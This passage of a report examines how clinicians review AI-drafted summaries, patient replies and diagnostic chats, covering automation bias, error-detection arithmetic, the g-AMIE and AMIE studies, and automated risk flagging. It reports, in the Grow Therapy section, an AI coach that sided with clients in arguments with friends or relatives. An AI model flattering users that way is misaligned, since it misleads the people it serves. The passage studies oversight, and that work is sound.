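The Pakistani trial had no group without access to AI. Its control group received error-free AI advice, which may have raised its scores, so the trial measures the difference between good and bad advice and cannot show whether bad advice is worse than none. A simulated study of 223 health professionals did compare their accuracy with a baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that correct AI support made accurate decisions much more likely in that study, while incorrect recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. Some of the gap in the Pakistani trial is therefore probably real harm from bad advice, though it is impossible to say how much.

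Vignettes are an imperfect stand-in for chart summaries because a vignette gives the reader the facts of the case, and the AI's mistake lies in the conclusion it draws from them. Wrong advice still lowered the physicians' scores, even though they had the evidence in front of them, more than 12 minutes per case and recent training. Busy clinicians are therefore probably susceptible to wrong statements in a summary too.

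But in a summary the mistake is usually in the facts. Mrs Pritchard's physician could reason flawlessly from a summary that leaves out the naproxen warning and still prescribe the drug. The trial did not test whether physicians notice that a fact is missing, so it gives no detection rate for omissions. It also left out the knowledge clinicians often have of their patients, which helps in practice. The advice in the trial was wrong in half of the cases, far more than anyone would tolerate from a tool in daily use. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, then tested whether warning signals reduce the effect.

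Clinicians seem to catch more errors when they can check an output quickly. Computers have long printed a suggested reading on electrocardiograms, the tracings of the heart's electrical activity. *Black Box Warning*, a review of LLMs in infectious disease consultations, mentions a study of readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians rejected three-quarters of these readings, compared with one-third of the faulty drafts in the study by Biro and colleagues, though 10% of the cases still led to unnecessary drugs. The tracing is normally on the same page as the computer's reading, so a trained clinician can compare the two in seconds. The two studies are too different for an exact comparison, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

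### The errors that survive review

A simple formula connects the quality of the drafts with the quality of the checking. If e is the share of drafts that contain an error and d is the detection rate, the share of drafts that still contain an error after review is:

R = e(1 − d)

The formula assumes that each faulty draft has one error and that clinicians do not add new errors while editing. Suppose a clinic sends 1,000 AI-drafted replies a month and 100 of them contain an error when drafted, so e is 10%. If clinicians catch one-third of the errors, as in the study by Biro and colleagues, about 67 faulty replies reach patients. The clinic then installs a better version of the tool, which makes errors in only 20 of every 1,000 drafts. The table shows the results under different assumptions about the clinicians.

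| | Drafts with an error | Share of errors caught | Faulty replies sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 100 | one-third | 67 |
| Better version, same checking | 20 | one-third | 13 |
| Better version, half as much caught | 20 | one-sixth | 17 |
| Better version, no checking | 20 | none | 20 |

The better version is safer in every row, even if clinicians stop checking its drafts altogether. This is always true when the new tool makes fewer errors than remained after clinicians reviewed the old tool's drafts. Those clinicians caught only a third of the errors, so a moderately better tool can make up for the loss of their review.

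A drop in vigilance can do more harm when clinicians start out careful. If they had caught 90% of the first version's 100 errors per 1,000 drafts, only 10 faulty replies would have gone out. If the new version makes 50 errors per 1,000 drafts, and clinicians relax because they see fewer mistakes and catch only 70%, 15 faulty replies go out. That is 50% more than before, even though the tool makes half as many errors.

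### What happens when errors become rare

Research on visual search suggests that people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

Specialists also miss more problems when problems are rare. In a 2013 study, Karla Evans and colleagues added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancers remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

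The effect might be larger for drafts than for screening images, because a radiologist at a screening session is there to find cancer, while a physician reading a draft reply also has to think about tone, the next appointment and the rest of the inbox. But some errors in text stand out without any search, such as a drug the patient has never taken.

If the effect carries over to drafts, the detection rates from experiments are probably too optimistic, because the experiments contain so many errors. Biro and colleagues put errors in 22% of their drafts, and in the Pakistani trial, the group given flawed advice saw errors in half of its cases. In the mammogram experiment with 27 radiologists, the supposed AI was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Sánchez writes that the researchers began with ten correct suggestions to establish the system's credibility. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of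 correct ratings among inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. A tool in daily use could produce thousands of correct outputs before its first serious error.

If clinicians catch a smaller share of errors as a tool improves, this would usually reduce the benefit of the improvement but not cancel it. In the breast screening study, radiologists missed a share of cancers two and a half times as large when cancer was rare, but they missed far fewer cancers per 1,000 images because there were so many fewer to find. By the same logic, a large drop in a tool's error rate should outweigh a moderate drop in clinicians' attention. The concern is with small improvements to a tool that clinicians already check well, because a drop in attention could outweigh them.

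The detection rate can also fall when clinicians are just as attentive as before. Suppose a batch of summaries contains 80 omissions and 20 fabrications, and clinicians catch 20% of the omissions and 70% of the fabrications, or 30 of the 100 errors. If a new automated check then removes all the fabrications, clinicians catch 16 of the 80 remaining errors, and the detection rate drops from 30% to 20%. The number of surviving errors falls only from 70 to 64, because clinicians were already catching 14 of the 20 fabrications. These numbers are invented, but omissions did outnumber fabrications in the Stanford and UCSF studies of summaries, and they are harder to see.

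### How much time checking takes

Clinicians could catch more errors by comparing every draft with the record, but this takes time. Neither the NYU pilot nor the Pakistani trial varied its time limit, so neither can show how many more errors clinicians would catch with more time. Two recent studies give some idea of when clinicians have time to spare.

Scout is a tool that Duke Health built to answer questions about a patient's record. It searches notes, test results and uploaded documents, writes an answer, and links each claim to the passage it came from. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested it with 20 doctors, nurses and other staff in seven specialties. Each participant completed ten tasks about patients they did not know, such as preparing a case for a meeting of cancer specialists. They did five with Scout and five with the EHR alone,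 in random order, and were told to verify their work when they used Scout.

A typical task took 9.67 minutes with the EHR alone and 6.03 minutes with Scout, a reduction of 37.6%. Senior physicians scored the finished work out of 10 without knowing whether participants had used Scout. Accuracy was 0.20 points higher with Scout. That difference could easily be chance, but the researchers could rule out a drop of half a point, the limit they had set. Completeness was 0.84 points higher, a clearer difference. Searching a long record by hand is tiring, and people probably miss things.

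This is the best evidence so far that a tool can save time without lowering the quality of reviewed work. We can't learn much from it about how well participants caught errors, because the researchers scored only the final result, which is something like R in the formula, not d. Scout may have made few errors in the first place, in which case the final work could be good even if participants checked lightly. An automated grader found no unsupported or incorrect claims in 47 of 70 Scout outputs, and when people checked a sample of the errors it flagged in the others, most turned out not to be errors.

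The participants themselves rated their performance slightly lower with Scout than without it, although the senior physicians disagreed. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel more confident about information they find themselves. Some doubt may be useful, since the physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues were confident in drafts they had failed to correct.

Scout users saved about three and a half minutes per task, which is enough time to follow several citations. Checking for everything Scout might have left out would use up more than the time saved, because clinicians would have to search the record again, which took nearly ten minutes by hand.

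### Why short replies save less

Replying to patients is a different kind of task because a reply often takes little time to write. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) used 146,000 patient portal conversations from a rural health system, most of them as training data for AI models. Several models then drafted replies to a few hundred other messages, and the researchers compared each draft with the clinician's own reply, which was usually only about 50 to 70 words long.

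The researchers estimated how much editing these drafts would need without having clinicians edit them. They trained an automated grader to find sentences in the clinician's reply that the draft already covered, and treated everything else as text to add or delete. The best models would have reduced editing by an estimated 25–26%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a prompt that described what good replies contain, covered 43% of what the clinicians had written, but only 20% of its own text matched theirs, so most of the editing would have been deletion.

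This measure probably overestimates the editing because it counts every difference as a correction. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the estimated reduction was only 24%. Clinicians clearly disagree about what to write, and a real clinician might accept a different but adequate draft. Errors also get through when clinicians accept drafts that only seem adequate.

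Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models with a basic prompt did so in only 2%. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug who wrote about constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that the medication might require some adjustment in diet. The physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Every sentence in such a draft can be reasonable, so a reviewer will notice the missing question only by thinking about the patient independently of the draft.

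According to Dartmouth, physicians may spend more time editing drafts than they would spend writing. This is plausible, but the researchers have not yet timed anyone. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, says colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that drafts help substantially when physicians have to edit less than 30% of the content, and that editing 75% may take longer than starting over. The NYU residents changed 31.5% of the AI hospital courses, close to Burdick's 30% threshold, though a hospital course takes much longer to write from scratch than a portal message.

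Measurements from hospitals that use AI replies suggest that the drafts save little time. Clinicians at NYU took about 20 seconds less per response when they used a draft, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. Opening the chart to confirm one test result could easily take that long. A reply about a prescription refill or an appointment may not need checking, but a single proper check of a reply about a blood thinner uses up the time saved.

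Clinicians also spend time on drafts they do not use. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a large health system in New York City, who used 19.4% of the drafts, or about one in five. If a clinician glances at each unused draft for five seconds, the time spent on four of them cancels out a 20-second saving on the one used.

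TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout* reports that patients at Columbia University Irving Medical Center got answers 29.5% faster when clinicians used the AI drafts, but overall response times rose by 8.6% after the hospital introduced the tool. The researchers thought that having to review each draft partly explained the slower responses. Both figures measure how long patients waited, so they don't show how much time clinicians spent working. Clinicians may also have used the drafts mostly for easy messages, which would exaggerate the first figure.

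Clinicians may spend much of their editing time on changes that have little to do with catching medical errors. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises work by Poursoltan and colleagues on which edits take longest. Edits to clinical interpretations took the most time per message, but scheduling edits were so frequent that they took more time in total.

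AI drafts therefore save the most time when information is slow to find but quick to confirm, as with Scout's citations. They save little when the reply is short and the facts behind it are scattered through the chart. If managers have already filled the time they expected to save with extra appointments, clinicians can stay on schedule only by checking less, so they catch a smaller share of errors. Reminding them to be careful doesn't give them more time to check.

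### What clinicians report about their own checking

Clinicians say they check most AI text, but not all of it. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 126 physicians, nurses and public health specialists at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania. Fifty-six of them used generative AI at least once a week for clinical documents, mostly referral letters and discharge summaries. Nearly all of these users relied on ChatGPT, on their own initiative and outside the EHR.

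On average, the regular users reported checking 70.3% of outputs line by line before adding them to the record. About 64% had found at least one error that could have affected a patient. Those who trusted the tools more tended to check less, though the relationship was modest. Since 73% of regular users and 77% of the others were concerned about errors, this concern did not seem to deter people from using AI.

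If clinicians do check 70.3% of outputs line by line, that share limits the detection rate. Assuming that errors are equally common in checked and unchecked outputs, and that clinicians find no errors in the unchecked ones, even perfect checking would catch only about 70% of errors. If clinicians find half of the errors in the outputs they check, the overall rate is about 35%, which happens to be close to the result that Biro and colleagues obtained. The rate for omissions would probably be lower still.

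The real figure may well be lower, because people tend to overstate how careful they are. Clinicians are not very accurate about other aspects of their AI use either. TechTarget reported that in the Stanford pilot of discharge summaries, more than 65% of clinicians thought the drafts saved them time, and nearly a third put the saving above 15 minutes per summary. The researchers measured no significant saving. The survey also cannot count errors that nobody noticed, so the 36% of users who had never come across a serious error may include some who missed one.

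### The trial of chart summaries at UCLA

These studies cover replies, hospital courses, diagnoses and searches of the record. There has been less research on how physicians use summaries before an appointment, which is when Mrs Pritchard's physician overlooks the naproxen warning. A randomised trial at UCLA Health (NCT07438743) should provide some of the missing evidence. It was designed to enrol 284 outpatient physicians and give half of them access to Epic's chart summaries for 90 days. Its record on Syfrah lists a completion date of 1 May 2026 but contains no results.

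When results from the UCLA trial are available, they will not include the rate at which physicians detect errors. The main outcome is how demanding physicians find it to prepare for a visit, on a scale from 0 to 400. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* also lists other outcomes, including time in the EHR, job satisfaction, usability and patients' experience. The trial could show that summaries make the work easier, which would be valuable, but not whether physicians notice when a summary is wrong. NYU Langone is planning a trial of its hospital course tool that would measure note quality and the time spent on notes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

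Missed errors would also be difficult to find later at UCLA, because the tool does not currently store its summaries in the patient's chart. If a physician there read a summary like Mrs Pritchard's and renewed the naproxen, nobody could later check the chart to see whether the summary had mentioned the instruction to stop it.

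## Reviewing conversations between patients and AI

Unlike UCLA's summaries, which leave no trace in the chart, a chat between a patient and an AI usually leaves a complete written record that a clinician can read later. Some developers rely on that record to let AI conduct the first part of a consultation without a clinician present.

In asynchronous review, a clinician checks the conversation after it ends and before the patient receives any medical advice. The AI asks about symptoms, past illnesses and medicines, then writes a summary for the clinician, often with possible diagnoses, a proposed plan and a draft message to the patient. The clinician compares these with the transcript, corrects any errors, and either approves the message or contacts the patient directly. The patient and clinician don't have to be free at the same time, so a patient can chat at night and a clinician can review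 the conversation the next morning.

Mrs Pritchard received her chatbot's reply about iron tablets the night before her physician saw the chat.

### What a transcript lets the reviewer check

Mrs Pritchard's whole chat is a few hundred words long, so her physician can read it in a minute or two and see that the digest left out the black stools. This is much easier than finding an omission in a chart summary. The transcript also contains the chatbot's exact words to her, which a digest may leave out. If the digest says "no dizziness", the physician can check the transcript to see whether Mrs Pritchard denied being dizzy or the model added a stock phrase.

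A physician who reads both the transcript and the summary can still miss a question that the chatbot never asked. Suppose it did not ask Mrs Pritchard whether she had felt faint on standing up, which can be a sign of serious blood loss. Neither document would mention faintness, so the physician would notice the gap only by thinking about the patient independently, as with draft replies to portal messages.

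The transcript also contains only what a patient can put into words. It won't show that Mrs Pritchard looks pale or has a fast pulse, and it ends when she closes the chat window. If she faints an hour later, the transcript in the physician's queue won't include it.

### How g-AMIE divides the work

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research system that interviews patients by text and suggests diagnoses. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapted it for asynchronous review in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. Their version, g-AMIE ("guardrailed AMIE"), runs on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and has three agents, each a component that prompts the model to do one job.

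The dialogue agent begins the interview by taking a general medical history, updating a running summary before each new question. Once it has enough information to list possible diagnoses, or reaches a turn limit, it asks questions meant to tell those diagnoses apart. At the end, it reads a summary back to the patient, invites corrections and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.

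The guardrail agent checks every reply before the patient sees it. It looks for individualised medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation about tests, treatment or lifestyle that is specific to that patient. If it finds any, it rewrites the reply, up to three times. When one patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE answered that it could not give a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities.

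Exactly what counts as advice is hard to define. Three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from older AMIE conversations and agreed 80% of the time. Vedadi and colleagues based the final labels on the two students who agreed most, and the guardrail model matched those labels about 96% of the time. Using only those two students probably made the task look clearer than it is. In one of the later test conversations, a patient gave a blood pressure reading, and g-AMIE replied that a more detailed log would help, "but for now, that's fine". The evaluator did not count this as definite advice, but a patient could take it as reassurance about the reading.

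A strict ban on advice would stop the AI from telling a patient with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance, so a clinic that uses such a ban needs an exception for emergencies.

After the interview, the note-writing agent produces a SOAP note, a standard four-part medical note. "Subjective" covers what the patient reports, "objective" covers measurements and examination findings, "assessment" lists possible diagnoses with reasons, and "plan" gives the next steps. The agent writes the first two parts from the transcript, uses them to work out the assessment and plan, and then writes a plain-language message to the patient.

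The first two parts have fixed headings, such as allergies and past surgery, and the agent must write "N/A" wherever the conversation contains no information. A reviewer who sees "N/A" under allergies knows that the chat did not establish whether the patient has any. But no form has a heading for every useful question, and Mrs Pritchard's note would have none for faintness.

Ten outpatient physicians helped design the review screen. In hour-long sessions, each described how they make decisions and then sketched the screen they would want. They all preferred the SOAP format, and they wanted to see the transcript and be able to edit the note. The resulting "clinician cockpit" has the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. Below the message, the physician chooses between sending it and asking for a follow-up consultation.

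### The simulation with 60 scenarios

Vedadi and colleagues tested the system with actors who played patients in 60 written scenarios. The actors went through each scenario three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. (Nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnose and treat patients, in many places under a physician's supervision.) Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice and write a SOAP note and a patient message. More experienced physicians then reviewed all the cases in the cockpit without knowing who or what had done the interview. A separate panel of 19 physicians rated the results.

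| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews that withheld individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Critical symptoms asked about | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Patient message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |

The critical symptoms came from a list of ten "red flags" for each scenario, symptoms that help to confirm or rule out a serious condition. g-AMIE asked about 64.2% of them on average, more than either human group. The researchers point out that a good clinician would not be expected to ask about all ten, so this is not a poor result. But reviewers routinely received interviews with several of these questions missing, and had to judge from the text whether any of them mattered.

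The comparison with physicians somewhat favors g-AMIE. Physicians learn to form and discuss a diagnosis as they talk, and those in the study had no training in interviewing by text without sharing their conclusions. The results are stronger evidence that AI can interview patients under these unusual constraints than that it does so better than physicians in their own clinics.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full consultation by text. The time for full consultations came from an earlier AMIE study, so the comparison is between two separate experiments. Typing is also slower than talking, so the saving over a spoken appointment may be smaller. Reviewers spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on those from the human interviewers, probably because g-AMIE's notes were much longer.

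The 93.3% acceptance rate (56 of 60 messages) is weaker evidence of approval than it appears, because it includes messages that the physicians had edited first. They saw no clinically significant reason to edit in only 55% of scenarios. Their only alternative to sending a message was to request another consultation. In interviews afterwards, reviewers said they would have liked to call the patient, order tests or arrange emergency care. Some of the accepted messages may have been the less bad of two options.

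### Why the physicians' edits did not help

The panel also compared the diagnoses before and after review. Across the 60 g-AMIE scenarios, the physicians' edits improved diagnostic quality in four, reduced it in 13 and left it about the same in 43. Their edits to the plan led to worse choices of tests but better arrangements for follow-up.

The panel did not think this was because the messages were already right. It judged the reviewers' final decision appropriate in half of the g-AMIE cases. In 43.3%, it thought the reviewer had not edited the patient message appropriately, and in the remaining 6.7% there was too little information to send one.

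One explanation is that g-AMIE's diagnoses left little to fix. It listed the correct diagnosis first in 81.7% of scenarios and somewhere on its list in 91.7%, so most changes to the list could only make it worse. Edits helped more often when a human had written the draft, improving diagnostic quality in 20% of the early-career physicians' cases and 16.7% of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants'. If this explanation is right, physicians should spend less time rewriting good assessments and more on the few cases where the AI is likely to be wrong, though those cases are hard to identify.

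It is also possible that physicians add little when they have only text to review. The reviewing physicians had not met the patient, could not ask questions, and got most of their information from the interview they were supposed to be checking. If so, sign-off makes a physician responsible for the advice without improving it much, and a hospital should not count the review as a strong safeguard. A two-minute phone call to the patient might be a better use of the physician's time.

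The setting may also be to blame. The reviewers had no training in the task and no real clinic to place the patient in. Some edited for billing or for the next clinician, which the panel may not have valued. Many of their edits shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by cutting the reasons for each diagnosis, and a rater looking for completeness could mark that down. Vedadi and colleagues expect trained reviewers to do better and describe their results as a lower bound. That seems optimistic, because a real inbox would bring interruptions and time pressure that the simulation lacked.

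The evidence fits a mixture of these explanations. The researchers' reading of the edits suggests that reviewers consistently corrected fabrications, which were about as common in g-AMIE's notes as in the human ones. In one case, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so ranked gallbladder inflammation as less likely. A reviewer can catch such a mistake by checking the transcript on the same screen. Physicians may well be good at checking facts against a transcript but much less good at improving a diagnosis from text alone.

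The study cannot show how good they are at either, because the researchers did not plant errors and count how many remained after review, as Biro and colleagues did with portal messages. Average quality also doesn't fully measure how well a safety check works. If review makes thirteen assessments slightly worse but stops one patient with a heart attack from staying at home, most people would want to keep the review. Sixty scenarios are too few to show how often that happens.

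### AMIE with real patients in Boston

AMIE's first trial with real patients took place at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, had 100 patients chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. At the end of the chat, this version told patients about possible diagnoses to discuss with their clinician.

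Because patients would see those conclusions straight away, a physician watched every chat live through a shared screen and could stop it, but no one had to. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, which reports on the version published in *The Lancet*, mentions one hallucination and five cases that needed clinical clarification. In one mistake, AMIE described a past operation as upcoming. The supervising physician stayed on the call after each chat and could correct such mistakes within minutes.

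The practice's clinicians were supposed to read the transcript and an AI summary before the appointment, but in 16 of the 60 visits for which they returned surveys (27%), they reported having had no chance to look at either document. They returned no surveys for the other 38 visits, so the share of the 98 attending patients whose material they read could be anywhere from 45%, if they read it for none of those visits, to 84%, if they read it for all of them.

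AMIE was separate from the practice's EHR, so research staff had to store each transcript securely and then email it to clinicians. Some clinicians also disliked receiving transcripts outside the time they set aside to prepare for clinic, because they ended up reviewing the same patient more than once. Brodeur and colleagues expect a direct link to the EHR to help. It should fix late delivery, but it won't give clinicians more time to read the transcripts.

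Clinicians who saw the material found it helpful in 33 of 44 cases, and in 25 they thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did during the visit. Whether this influence was good or bad depends on the quality of the AI's list of diagnoses. The supervising physicians warned that clinicians might anchor on the list, settling on the first diagnosis they read.

One clinician rated the chat as somewhat harmful because, according to Libnanews' *AMIE*, seeing lymphoma among the possible diagnoses could have made the patient anxious. Reading the transcript before the visit would have prepared the clinician for a worried patient, but the patient would already have been worrying for up to five days.

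The absence of safety stops is reassuring only for patients like these. The practice had already screened out people who needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. None of the participants needed to go to an emergency department, so the study could not test whether AMIE would send patients there when necessary. A larger randomised study with Included Health, a US provider of virtual care, should provide more evidence. Schaekermann and Chen announced it in February 2026 in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, and Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes it as ongoing.

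### Whether physicians copied the AI in the PreA trial

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial in China, which looked for signs that physicians were adopting an AI's conclusions as their own. The chatbot, PreA, is built on an OpenAI model. It interviews patients in the waiting room and writes a referral report for the specialist, with a history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients of 111 specialists at two hospitals to use PreA alone, to use it with help from staff, or not to use it.

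The physicians spent an average of 15 seconds reading each PreA report. Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA alone, 28.7% less than the 4.41 minutes when they had not used it. Physicians in the trial also saw about 15% more patients per shift than similar colleagues outside it, which suggests that they used the time saved to see more patients rather than to read the reports more closely.

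To check whether physicians were copying the AI's wording or habits, the researchers trained a classifier to tell which of 876 clinical notes the physicians had written for patients who had used PreA. Copying should have made those notes differ from the rest, but the classifier did about as well as chance. The two sets of notes also showed no significant difference in the number of diagnoses, tests or treatments.

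This evidence that physicians did not directly adopt the AI's content is less compelling than Tao and colleagues say, because the trial made copying difficult. The researchers had physicians view the report on the patient's phone specifically to stop them from pasting it into their notes. Most hospitals would put such a report inside the EHR, a click away from the note.

The test could also miss influence that doesn't change the style of a note. A physician who accepts PreA's suggestion of gastritis without much thought may write the same two lines as one who reached that diagnosis independently. Many notes had no diagnosis, but where physicians had recorded one, it nearly always agreed with PreA's. This could mean that the AI was usually right or that the physicians followed it. And 63 of the 111 physicians named the preliminary diagnostic suggestions among the features they valued most,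 so the suggestions probably had some effect on their thinking.

The trial therefore shows that a short AI report can speed up a very short consultation without obvious changes in what physicians write down, but it does not show whether they would have noticed a wrong report in 15 seconds.

### Messages that turn urgent while they wait

The PreA reports reached a physician who was about to see the patient. If the review of a chat is delayed, the patient may get worse in the meantime.

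Suppose 40 patients chat with a clinic's AI overnight and each review takes six minutes. A physician who starts at eight will finish at noon if nothing interrupts her. If she works in order of arrival, a patient who reported chest pain just before eight will wait about four hours. The software can move urgent cases to the top of the list, but only if it recognises them. In the g-AMIE simulation, plans from both the AI and the human interviewers sometimes failed to recommend urgent care when the scenario called for it, and a case like that would be queued as routine.

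CARE-link, an open-source system from researchers in Ghana and Germany, is meant to bring such cases forward. *Clinical Assistant for Remote Engagement Link (CARElink)* (Adjei, Tettey and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system connects WhatsApp to a health record for women with gestational diabetes, a form of diabetes that begins in pregnancy. Patients write or send voice messages in English or Twi, a Ghanaian language, and an LLM replies with education, reminders and answers to questions. The LLM can draw on the patient's record and earlier chats.

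A second AI component reads the conversations. When the patient comes to the clinic, it can draft two fields in the visit record, current complaints and patient history, which the clinician then edits or accepts. This should help with symptoms that the patient mentioned weeks earlier and has since forgotten. The component also looks for possible emergencies between visits and lists them in a "Priority Cases" panel on the clinic's dashboard.

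In an example from Adjei and colleagues, a woman who was nine months pregnant reported bleeding after a fall, dizziness and a feeling that the baby was coming out. The software flagged her messages and put her on the panel. She needed help within minutes, but the panel helps only if somebody is looking at it. The published description does not assign anyone to watch the panel or set a time limit for a response. In its outline of the workflow, clinicians review these findings while documenting a visit, which for this patient could be days too late. The paper describes the software and includes no results from patients, so it is not evidence that the system is unsafe or that it works.

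Even in a well-staffed clinic, it can be unclear who is responsible for the queue. In the Boston study, when a resident was due to see the patient, the transcript of the pre-visit interview went to the resident and not to the attending physician who would oversee the plan. This was sensible because residents there work with different attendings unpredictably, but it meant the attending supervised the visit without having received the transcript. With a shared inbox, each team member may assume someone else has read the message.

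Vedadi and colleagues describe how Alan Health, a telehealth company, assigns every conversation with its chatbot, Mo, to a particular general practitioner, who must rate each of the chatbot's replies within 15 minutes. The doctor can edit a reply or take over, and reads the whole transcript at the end. Patients get a quick check from a named doctor, but the service can handle only as many chats as its doctors have time to follow. Asynchronous review removes that limit by having patients wait, so the clinic has to decide how long a wait is acceptable and tell patients what to do if they get worse before the review.

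### When there are too many conversations to read

Reviewers cannot read every transcript once there are enough conversations. Grow Therapy, a US mental health company, offers an AI coach that its therapists' clients can use between sessions, and clients have had 352,649 conversations with it. At two minutes each, reading them all would take one person about six years of full-time work. Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the company, argue in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* that reviewing everything would also be unsafe, because people watching for rare events lose concentration within about half an hour.

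The company uses a second LLM to assess each message while the client is chatting with the AI coach. If the model detects a serious risk, such as active suicidal thoughts, the software pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line number and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. For milder concerns, the coach asks about safety and suggests sources of help. The client gets some response immediately, even if the therapist is asleep. The therapist can also read the client's conversations at any time.

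Clinicians at the company then review some of the conversations, all of which are scored by an automated grader. They review safety events first, and they select unusually long or low-scoring conversations more often than others. Through these reviews, they found that the software was sending people with panic symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, and they changed its thresholds. They also noticed that the coach tended to take the client's side in arguments with friends or relatives when it should have helped the client think about both sides. This pattern was easier to see across many conversations, since a therapist reading only one might have thought the coach was just being supportive.

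This approach suits coaching better than diagnosis, since the coach has instructions not to diagnose, recommend medication or change treatment. It also depends heavily on the second model, because if that model misses a suicidal client, the chat continues and no one receives a notification. Scult and colleagues do not report how often this happens. The clinicians also review a random sample of unflagged conversations, which gives them some chance of finding missed emergencies. If one unflagged conversation in 10,000 contained a missed emergency, though, they would have to read about 10,000 to expect to find one.

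## How flags become alerts, and why clinicians stop responding

Software that flags urgent patients can miss someone who needs help, such as a suicidal client whose messages never trigger a warning. It can also flag so many people who are fine that clinicians stop paying attention. With any given model, reducing one of these problems usually makes the other worse.

### From data to action

The University of California San Diego (UCSD) uses a model called COMPOSER to warn emergency department staff about sepsis. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Every hour, the software collects each patient's vital signs, laboratory results, medications and medical history from the EHR, and the model turns them into a risk score. If the score passes a set threshold, a nurse sees an alert.

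Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, explain that the hospital chose nurses to receive the alerts because they open patients' charts often. An emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients and might not open the right chart for some time. The nurse acknowledges the alert by picking a reason, such as "No Infection Suspected" or "Will Notify MD Immediately". Nurses chose the second for more than half of the alerts and closed only about 6% without giving a reason.

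An alert helps the patient only if the nurse reaches a physician and the physician orders treatment. An acknowledgement shows that someone saw the alert, but a hospital has to look at what happened next to find out whether it helped.

### Thresholds in numbers and in words

A hospital can change the alert threshold for a numerical score. The second version of Epic's sepsis model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for initial testing, according to Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, but each health system chooses its own. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found that four US health systems would need thresholds ranging from 14 to 37 to catch 60%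 of their sepsis cases. A hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected.

An LLM that sorts patients' messages usually produces a label, such as "urgent" or "routine", and may not provide a numeric score with an adjustable cutoff. The threshold then depends on the prompt's wording and any examples in it. A prompt that defines "urgent" as "may need care today" should flag more messages than one that defines it as "may be life-threatening", but the effect of a wording change can be hard to predict.

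*CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gave 11 models descriptions of symptoms and recorded whether each reply asked for more information or recommended self-care, non-urgent care or urgent care. It tested the models without instructions and then with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Urgent cases missed, without and with the instruction | Other cases treated as urgent, without and with the instruction |
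|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7%, 9.8% | 18.3%, 16.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 37.3%, 25.5% | 5.5%, 7.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.7%, 23.5% | 14.2%, 8.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 5.9%, 19.6% | 20.2%, 6.4% |

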